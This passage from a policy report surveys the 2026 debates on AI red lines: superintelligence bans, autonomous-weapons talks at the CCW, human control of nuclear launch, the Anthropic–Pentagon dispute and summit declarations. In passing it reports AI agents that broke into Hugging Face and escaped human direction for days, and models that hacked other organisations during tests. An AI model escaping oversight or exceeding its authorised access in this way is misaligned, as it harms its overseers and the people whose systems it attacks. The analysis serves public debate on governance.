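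If Miotti is right, a government that cheats gains nothing, but this deters only governments that believe it. One that thinks it can control a superintelligence still has a reason to build one in secret. The reply therefore works only if the least worried major power also comes to fear losing control, or if inspectors can catch it cheating. The MIRI paper acknowledges that leaders may have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project abroad and leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

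Ball argued that a ban without global enforcement would only delay superintelligence. His deepest worry was that an organisation able to enforce a ban everywhere would have "essentially unchecked power". The blogger Scott Alexander questioned whether enforcement would have to take that form, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. Scher and colleagues add that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made.

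This is a good answer if superintelligence is close and its owners can control it, but a weaker one if superintelligence is far away, because the surveillance would start immediately. Ball's objection also applies more to some parts of the agreement than to others. Counting chips in data centres resembles inspecting nuclear plants. Monitoring what thousands of researchers are working on is more dangerous, particularly in countries where the police already watch scientists.

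### Three texts from 2026

The Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026. The declaration came out of a meeting in New Orleans that January and contains 33 principles in five groups: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrations of power, protecting human experience, preserving liberty, and making companies accountable. One principle repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence. Another requires powerful systems to have an off-switch that lets operators shut them down promptly.

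A third principle, which sets no condition for lifting the ban, prohibits AI systems designed so that they can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. This is close to the Beijing red lines, but the words "designed so that" create a loophole, because a developer could say that its coding agent learned to copy itself without anyone designing it to.

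By 5 December 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* had 908 individual signatories and the support of 313 organisations, including trade unions and evangelical groups. The individual signatories include Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft. Signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so Suleyman's signature does not necessarily mean that he wants a legal ban on superintelligence.

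In another poll commissioned by the institute, 69 per cent of 1,004 likely US voters agreed with the ban and 9 per cent disagreed, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). Support for the broader programme was 80 per cent to 10, but that question was rather one-sided because one option combined human control with protected children, strong privacy and accountable companies, while the other offered fast progress and few rules. The question on superintelligence is better evidence, although respondents were asked to agree with a principle without any mention of a ban's drawbacks.

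The second text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), is a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons from a July meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts near Rome. Most of it concerns disarmament and keeping launch decisions under human control, and it does not mention superintelligence. However, it includes a rule that "no organisation should initiate, and no government should permit" fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor it and, if necessary, stop it.

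Engineers could test this condition, at least in part, by trying to halt a system while it works, which makes it more practical than waiting for a scientific consensus. But it applies only to "fully-automated" improvement, so a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each new model without really understanding the changes. The participants also asked for shared mechanisms for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called the declaration a useful starting point that governments still have to turn into rules.

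*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies, followed on 28 July. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the text and gives an early count of 1,224 signatories. The count had reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By one early tally, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, as had 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff.

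The employees want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but they do not ask for a ban or an immediate slowdown. They argue that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording.

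The request was modest enough that people with very different hopes signed. One OpenAI employee looks forward to "a pantheon of artificial superintelligences", while another, Micah Carroll, thinks the world may urgently need a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Ball, who had since joined OpenAI, also signed and said it would be negligent to have no plan for slowing down if that became necessary. Signing was consistent with Ball's criticism of the 2025 statement, because the letter asks for the practical work that Ball had found missing there.

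Supporters of a ban were more critical. Nate Soares of MIRI accused the signatories of downplaying the danger and said that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it immediately. Miotti argues that moving more slowly towards superintelligence does nothing about the threat of extinction. That seems too strong, since extra time could help researchers make systems safer. The tools would also help Miotti's campaign, because governments can't enforce a ban on development without some way to check who is training what.

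On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a small voluntary slowdown in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Anthropic currently decides when to resume training, and its competitors don't have to wait. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei also proposed laws to require risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators and to help manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

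## Limits on machines deciding to kill

Diplomats have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014, longer than any other AI red line. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who launches it may not know what it will hit, or exactly where and when. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty through which states ban or restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The talks are narrower in scope than UNESCO's hedged sentence on life-and-death decisions or the Rome appeal's absolute ban, which also apply outside war.

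### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, has one of the clearest proposals. In May 2021 the ICRC recommended two bans and a set of restrictions:

- no autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- no autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons"
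- limits on all other autonomous weapons, covering what they may attack, how long and how widely they may operate, whether civilians may be nearby, and how people supervise them and switch them off.

Only the ban on targeting people is a red line in the strict sense. The ban on unpredictable weapons depends on how well a weapon must be understood, and armies will disagree about that. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) reports that Cordula Droege, the ICRC's director for international law, considers machines targeting people a moral boundary that nobody may cross, though she doesn't want to ban every autonomous weapon.

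The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language for this ban, which would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". Most of that phrase comes from the treaty against anti-personnel mines. The ICRC counts mines as simple autonomous weapons because a mine explodes when somebody steps on it, without anyone choosing who that will be.

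The main restriction on weapons that remain legal is that they may target only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These are military targets wherever they are, whereas a civilian bus is one only while it is carrying soldiers, and it may be carrying commuters again by the time an autonomous weapon finds it.

### Dignity, accountability and predictability

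Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, argues that autonomous weapons that target people reduce them to data and let a machine decide who lives and who dies (AFP interview in HeadTopics, *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*). On this view, no one should be killed unless another person has considered whether to kill them, even if the machine never makes a mistake.

An artillery crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider its victims individually either, so the dignity argument doesn't easily explain why a shell is acceptable and a drone is not. The argument also seems to support a wider ban than the ICRC wants. Under the ICRC's proposal, an autonomous weapon could attack a tank with four people inside, because its sensors would be set to detect the tank. The attack would kill the crew without any human having considered them.

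The accountability argument is about who is responsible for an unlawful killing. Suppose a drone kills a family after mistaking them for an enemy patrol. The commander chose an area rather than a specific target, the programmers finished their work years earlier, and the manufacturer's tests found no problems. Courts generally convict people of war crimes only if they acted with intent or knowledge, so each has a defence. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be responsible only if they have meaningful control over a weapon, which requires understanding how it works.

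States could close part of this gap in accountability. They are already responsible for what their forces do, and they could make it a crime to launch a weapon without understanding it. Such a law would work for weapons that a careful commander can understand, but it would do little about weapons that nobody understands. Accountability is therefore a better argument for banning unpredictable weapons than for banning every weapon that targets people.

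The third argument rests on existing law. Under the laws of war, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that these are judgements about particular circumstances and that the law requires people to make them. With an autonomous weapon, people can make them only until the weapon is activated. The commander therefore has to be satisfied by then that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area of operation and for as long as it operates, will be lawful.

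A commander can do this for warships on the open sea, but hardly for people, because a person's legal status can change within seconds. A soldier who is unconscious, badly wounded or surrendering is protected. A soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may look to a sensor much like one lifting a rifle to fire. Even governments disagree about signals such as the white flag, which Belgium and France take to mean surrender and the United States and Canada take to mean a wish to talk. A civilian's status can also depend on motive. Someone who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but someone who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft.

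This is the strongest of the three arguments because it explains why the ICRC draws its line between people and tanks. Its weakness, unlike the dignity argument, is that it depends on what machines can recognise, and they are improving.

### The military case for autonomy

Armies want autonomous weapons partly because people are too slow to stop an incoming missile and because enemies jam the radio links that pilots need to control drones. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that in the war between Russia and Ukraine, AI takes over many drones for the last 500 metres of their approach. Governments also fear that if they hold back, their rivals will build such weapons anyway.

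Another argument is that machines may make fewer mistakes than soldiers. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that autonomous weapons had large advantages which could reduce harm, and saw no convincing reason for new bans, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued in more detail that a machine doesn't panic, take revenge or shoot first out of fear of dying, and that it can hold its fire until it is sure. Soldiers do kill civilians for those reasons. If machines killed civilians half as often, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths.

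The Russian delegate gave no figures. A fair comparison would also include remotely piloted drones. Their pilots are also out of danger and can wait just as patiently, so much of the benefit Arkin describes doesn't require autonomy.

Average error rates can also mislead because, unlike one frightened soldier's mistake, a fault in a recognition model is present in every drone that runs it, and an enemy who discovers the fault can exploit it. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the reasons machines are less reliable in war than in tests. Still, if somebody showed that machines were better than people at recognising surrender, the legal argument would lose most of its force and supporters of a ban would have to rely on the argument about dignity.

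These limits are also hard to verify. As ynet's *ברית מפתיעה* points out, autonomy is software inside drones, missiles and gun turrets that armies already own. Inspectors could count the drones in a warehouse, but a software update could remove the pilot's role the next day.

### A warship and a drone

Human control is meaningful if it is informed, timely and able to change the outcome. Two imaginary cases show what this requires.

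In the first, a warship detects a missile 10 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres per second, which gives the crew 33 seconds. The ship's defence system is already in automatic mode and fires at anything with the speed, size and direction of an incoming missile. Nobody approves the shot, but operators are watching and can cancel it.

In the second case, an army sends 20 drones over an enemy-held town. Each searches for 40 minutes and attacks any adult who appears to be carrying a rifle. After 25 minutes, one finds a man with a long object on his shoulder and dives at him. He could be a soldier, a farmer with a shotgun, or a soldier on his way to surrender.

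| Is human control... | Warship | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| informed? | Yes. The crew knows what a missile looks like on radar and has checked for airliners | No. The commander knows the description but not who will match it |
| timely? | Yes. The crew made its checks recently, and the facts are unlikely to have changed | No. The commander's decision is 25 minutes old, and a person can surrender in seconds |
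| able to change the outcome? | Yes. An operator can cancel the shot | Only if the link works and somebody is watching that drone |

On this view, people can exercise meaningful control in advance if the situation is simple and stable enough. The ICRC would ban the drones but allow the warship's system, which resembles weapons that navies have used for decades.

The army could fix the second case by having each drone send pictures to an operator and wait for a decision. The operator would need time to look at the pictures, some knowledge of the area, and the freedom to refuse. If twenty drones each sent the same operator an alert within one minute, the operator would have three seconds to judge each person and would approve by reflex.

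Large numbers of targets don't prove that this has happened. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* reports that the Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war against Iran, or one every 86 seconds, in a campaign that used AI to help with targeting. But fifty officers working twelve-hour shifts would have had 36 minutes for each target, so the quality of the review depended on how many people shared the work and what they could see.

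### Where the definitions diverge

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes AI that only recommends targets to people and drones that lock on to a target a pilot has already picked, as many drones in Ukraine do. The proposed bans may therefore not cover much of the current harm from military AI and drones. Mother Jones cites a UN finding that drone strikes caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026, but only some of those drones were even partly autonomous.

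The CCW's group of governmental experts defines autonomous weapons by what they can do. In September 2026 its chair explained that the definition doesn't depend on a system's purpose or main function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A drone with an autonomous mode would apparently count even on a mission where a pilot approves every strike. The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that officers have picked, such as a particular formation, and a category such as "tanks". The definition covers a weapon that selects which tanks to attack.

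Governments disagree even more about what control means. Türkiye told the same meeting that people need not control a weapon constantly and directly, and that it may act autonomously within limits a person authorised beforehand. On that reading, the commander who chose the town, the 40 minutes and the description of a target has already controlled the twenty drones. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. Campaigners insist on "meaningful human control" partly to exclude such readings.

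The experts' December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), was more demanding than the Turkish reading. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through measures such as limits on the types of target, area, duration and number of attacks, a way to switch the weapon off in time, and safeguards against a weapon significantly changing its own mission through learning. But the draft introduced these measures with "should".

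### The expert text and the October vote

The draft's prohibitions used firmer language but added little to existing law. One banned the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war, which is already illegal. The draft did not include the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. In August 2026 the ICRC asked the experts to add it, so that the text would do more than restate existing law. It also urged them to keep the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable.

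The experts at the UN talks on killer robots adopted their final report on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, ethics, or the design and development of weapons. According to ynet, which cites the Washington Post, the two countries also had the experts delete a requirement that a person approve targets identified by algorithms. The report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, which the American delegate praised.

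Far more governments want rules than this outcome suggests. In autumn 2023, 164 states supported the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. On 29 October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China was among the nine states that abstained. It says it supports a binding agreement once conditions are ripe, which doesn't commit it to anything before then.

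The United States was not among the opponents in 2023 or in 2024, when the vote was 166 to 3, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). But in December 2025 it voted against the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), which passed by 164 votes to 6. None of these resolutions is binding. The CCW decides by consensus among its 128 parties, so one state can block what all the others want.

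### The November 2026 conference

The CCW holds a review conference every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the parties start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time.

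The most detailed account of the bargaining comes from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the changes in wording are clear enough without the commentary:

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
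| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The United States also resisted a binding protocol, and in October it had proposed spending five years on a non-binding one. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's report, which is based on The Guardian's, accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. According to the same report, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement, so Russia's veto may have spared some other governments from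 objecting.

Dropping the word "negotiate" from the mandate matters less than leaving out prohibitions and leaving open whether the instrument will be binding. The UN committee that wrote the 2024 cybercrime convention, a project Russia had started, had a mandate to "elaborate" it, and it produced a treaty. The experts now have two years to develop the instrument and may recommend making it a protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding agreement "is still open", according to Anews. But the parties would have to adopt any protocol by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block it in 2028 as well.

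Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules must now look elsewhere. Campaigners have done this before, winning treaties on mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW. A majority in the General Assembly could also start negotiations, and no single state could stop it. Critics of this route, including some supporters of binding rules, worry about dividing the work. South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate but warned in September against moving the talks, because the CCW includes the major military powers. Their membership helps little if they use it to prevent any rules. A separate treaty wouldn't bind them, but it would contain the ban on targeting people and give their allies and arms suppliers a rule to follow or reject in public.

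### The A Coruña declaration

Governments have also tried to agree on principles for military AI, which should be easier than agreeing on a ban. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration with 20 principles. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

The signatories accept the use of AI in military activities and promise to manage it, although Asia Financial, in a report based on Reuters, calls the text a declaration "against" that use. They affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, encourage clear chains of command, and support risk assessments, testing and training. They also agree to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". A government could sign the declaration and still deploy the twenty drones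 from the example, as long as it had tested them and an officer was responsible.

Around 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a milder text at earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul. A researcher who advised on the process said that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even though the text wasn't binding. Several delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their enemies do. The low number of signatures suggests that softer wording doesn't always attract more states. In October, far more countries voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons, perhaps because a vote to negotiate doesn't yet require any army to change what it does.

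### Nuclear launch

The United States and China support the narrowest limit in this field. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government recorded this in its own account of the meeting. They signed no agreement and provided for no inspections, but the statement reads like a red line because it names one decision and has no exception.

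A machine can shape a decision without making it. Suppose an AI warning system reports with high confidence that missiles are on their way, and a president has ten minutes to respond. The president makes the final decision, as the 2024 statement requires, but everything the president knows about the attack came from the machine. The July 2026 declaration of the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly rules out automated launch decisions and also calls for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, which is meant to cover cases like this. Governments would have to define "reckless", since it is a matter of degree.

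In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted against the resolution: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. They may have objected to its reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, or to outside demands about how their command systems work, rather than to human control itself. The United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions.

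Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, the week of the Geneva conference. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to all weapons, but no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and gave no details.

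The difference between the two versions could matter, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, as when an operator presses a button every three seconds. In Geneva, the United States mentioned the leaders' conversation about human control while resisting a binding protocol on the same subject. An unwritten understanding between two presidents is easier to accept than a protocol, because no one can show that either side has broken the understanding.

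### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can refuse to supply a technology that governments have not banned. The US military was already using Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and refused restrictions from a supplier.

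The two limits are narrower than they sound. The surveillance limit protects only Americans, whereas the UNESCO and Rome texts protect everyone. The weapons limit was conditional. In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. His objection uses the predictability argument but not the dignity argument, so better models could meet it. The weapons limit also allows the military to use Claude for work that ends with a human decision. Mother Jones lists Claude among the tools that the Pentagon has been using in the war against Iran.

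After the talks broke down, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label is meant for suppliers whose products an adversary could use for spying or sabotage, and it can shut a company out of defence contracts. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. A single company's refusal therefore could not keep frontier AI out of military systems.

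The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in mid-November that the ruling still stood.

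The appeals court's reasoning could affect any developer that wants to set limits for a military customer. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A developer can't send inspectors to a classified network, so to enforce its limits it must be able to train the model to refuse certain tasks or to stop providing it. If either ability is grounds for excluding a supplier, a company can keep its red line only by giving up the contract.

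## What governments have signed on advanced AI since 2023

Campaigners have asked governments to ban the most dangerous kinds of AI and to back the bans with independent checks and penalties. Governments have responded with declarations, mostly from international summits, in which they promise to cooperate, test models and share information. None of the declarations forbids a developer to build or release anything. The closest thing to a ban is a promise companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit not to build or release a model in extreme cases.

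### The first summits

| Summit | Typical operative verbs | United States signed? | China signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "affirm", "resolve", "encourage" | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | "recognise", "encourage" | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | "affirm", "note", "underline" | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "recognize", "take note" | Yes | Yes |

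Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park, and 28 countries supported its declaration, according to Digital Watch's *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety*. They "affirm" that AI should be safe, "resolve" to keep talking and to support research on the risks, and acknowledge that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU came closer to setting a limit. They "recognise" that severe risks could come from models that evade human oversight or copy themselves without explicit human approval, the danger that the Beijing scientists' first red line had addressed two months earlier. The ministers wanted to identify thresholds of severe risk in time for the next summit, in Paris, but the Paris statement contains none. Its roughly 60 signatories only "note" the promises that companies made in Seoul.

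The United States refused to sign the declaration in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. Britain also refused, but complained that the text offered too little on global governance and national security.

### The companies' "intolerable" risks

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company had adequately reduced them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

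This is a conditional prohibition, and it covers development as well as release. But each company chooses its own thresholds, runs its own tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A typical framework names a dangerous ability, sets out tests for it, and lists the safeguards a company needs before it releases a model with that ability. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned models that could substantially help someone with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold, so it released the model with tighter security and stronger filters. Some frameworks also had a rule for halting development, such as Meta's of February 2025, under which the company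 would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe if the company found no way to reduce the risk.

Competition soon weakened these rules. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy so that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic went further in February 2026, dropping its 2023 commitment to pause training, whatever its competitors did, if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. Its new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, and adds regular public risk reports.

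Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. It had also found that tests often couldn't clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some safeguards for the highest levels, such as security against a major state's hackers, were probably beyond any company acting alone. Anthropic had hoped governments would turn the thresholds into rules for everyone, but they had not.

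The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. The change is also hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul. Anthropic could correctly reply that the Seoul text left the thresholds to each company, but that means a company can delete a red line as easily as it wrote it. If a pause works only when competitors pause too, governments have to impose it.

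### Four texts from 2026

| Text | Signatories | Any "must"? | Threshold or deadline | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration, February | 87 states, including the United States and China, plus the EU and a UN fund | None | None | Any mention of risk or of human control |
| Finnish-Norwegian call, September | 20 states and the European Commission at launch; 32 states by 20 November | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | Unspecified capability thresholds; no deadline | A duty to stop; the United States and China |
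| Paris Declaration, November | 6 states and 10 companies at first; 18 leaders of states and 11 of AI companies two weeks later | Only about companies' internal governance | None | A rule on when to shut a model down; the United States, China, Google and Meta |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, November | The hosts, Barbados and the UN, issued it | None reported | None reported; the UN chief separately asked for a framework within a year | Firm funding; visible American or Chinese support |

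The New Delhi summit was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Before it opened, the petition *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again* urged Canada's delegation to argue for binding safety standards and for red lines defining when development must stop. Canada then endorsed a declaration without binding safety standards or such red lines.

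The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration uses "voluntary" ten times and never uses "must". The signatories "take note" of seven initiatives and documents, including a charter on sharing AI resources and a playbook on training workers. In diplomatic language, a government can take note of a document without approving it.

UNN's *86 countries signed a declaration on "safe" artificial intelligence* is misleading, because neither "safe" nor "safety" appears in the declaration. The signatories wanted AI to be "secure, trustworthy and robust", and they said it was important to understand "potential security aspects" better. The leaders in New Delhi can't have argued much about this, because a draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated eight days before the summit, is almost identical to the final text.

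### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel's reports are meant to be relevant to policy but not prescriptive. It can therefore tell governments how close AI systems are to copying themselves reliably, but proposing a ban on such systems would exceed its mandate.

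The UN panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, gave supporters of red lines useful evidence. The panel warned that AI was developing faster than scientific understanding and government policy, with no guarantee against catastrophic harm (Reuters, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report*, Business Standard, 2026). In September it described existing safeguards as "unravelling". Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

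At the Global Dialogue in Geneva that July, Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. *Drawing the Line* (2026), by the human rights group Global Partners Digital, also called for prohibitions on AI systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* records that participants in consultations around the dialogue wanted prohibitions or moratoriums on AI incompatible with human dignity, and wanted affected communities to help decide where to draw the lines.

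The governments showed less interest. Delegations from 163 countries took part, and the diplomats who chaired the meeting wrote a summary that nobody had to sign. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes as human rights, children, international cooperation, and gaps in access to AI, capacity and infrastructure. Red lines are not among them. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

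### The Finnish-Norwegian call

By September, the break-in at Hugging Face had made the danger more concrete. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a one-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Other signatories included Germany, Canada, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Australia.

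The appeal contains the firmest statement in the four texts: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." Nearly everyone would agree with this, but it works badly as a red line because the signatories named no act that would break it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had clearly escaped human direction for some days, yet a reader could not tell from the appeal whether OpenAI had broken a rule, or what should follow if it had.

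The appeal's three requests are weaker than that sentence. The signatories first ask companies to develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. They want companies, not legislators, to write the protocols, and it is unclear who would make the tests mandatory, although some news reports presented the request as a demand for binding rules. Second, they ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.

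Campaigners had asked for earlier checks. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, reproduced in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, calls for "pre-development review" of highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control. The difference from "pre-deployment" review matters because most of the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI had never deployed.

The third request is that UN members "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The last phrase is the closest any group of governments comes in these texts to tying an international response to what a model can do.

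Suppose governments set up the institution and choose, as one threshold, a model's ability to break into a company's servers without human help. A government laboratory finds that a new model can do this and reports it. The institution then invites its member states to a meeting, where they can question the developer, compare evidence and issue a statement. Meanwhile, the developer may go on training and selling the model, because crossing the threshold only triggers a meeting.

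The scientists in Venice had wanted much stronger action at a threshold, where states could have required experts' approval for further training. The Finnish-Norwegian version is closer to Article 4 of the NATO treaty, under which members consult when one of them feels threatened but don't have to act afterwards.

A meeting could still be worth having. To know when to hold it, governments would have to agree on a threshold, measure it and share the results, all of which a treaty with real bans would also require. The first meeting might be due immediately, since the signatories' appeal mentions AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". But the signatories have promised only to explore the idea, and they have set no deadline.

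### The Paris Declaration

Emmanuel Macron's summit on 9 November produced a longer text that both companies and governments signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone appear in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later. The Dutch copy also adds "verification" to the matters on which participants saw an urgent need for results.

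Most usefully, developers promise to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down any model operations "within their control", even while they are still training a model or using it only internally. OpenAI signed this promise, which covers the situation in which its agents escaped. However, developers don't promise to use these mechanisms under any stated conditions. The words "within their control" also exclude copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded, which presumably made it easier for Mistral AI and Hugging Face to sign.

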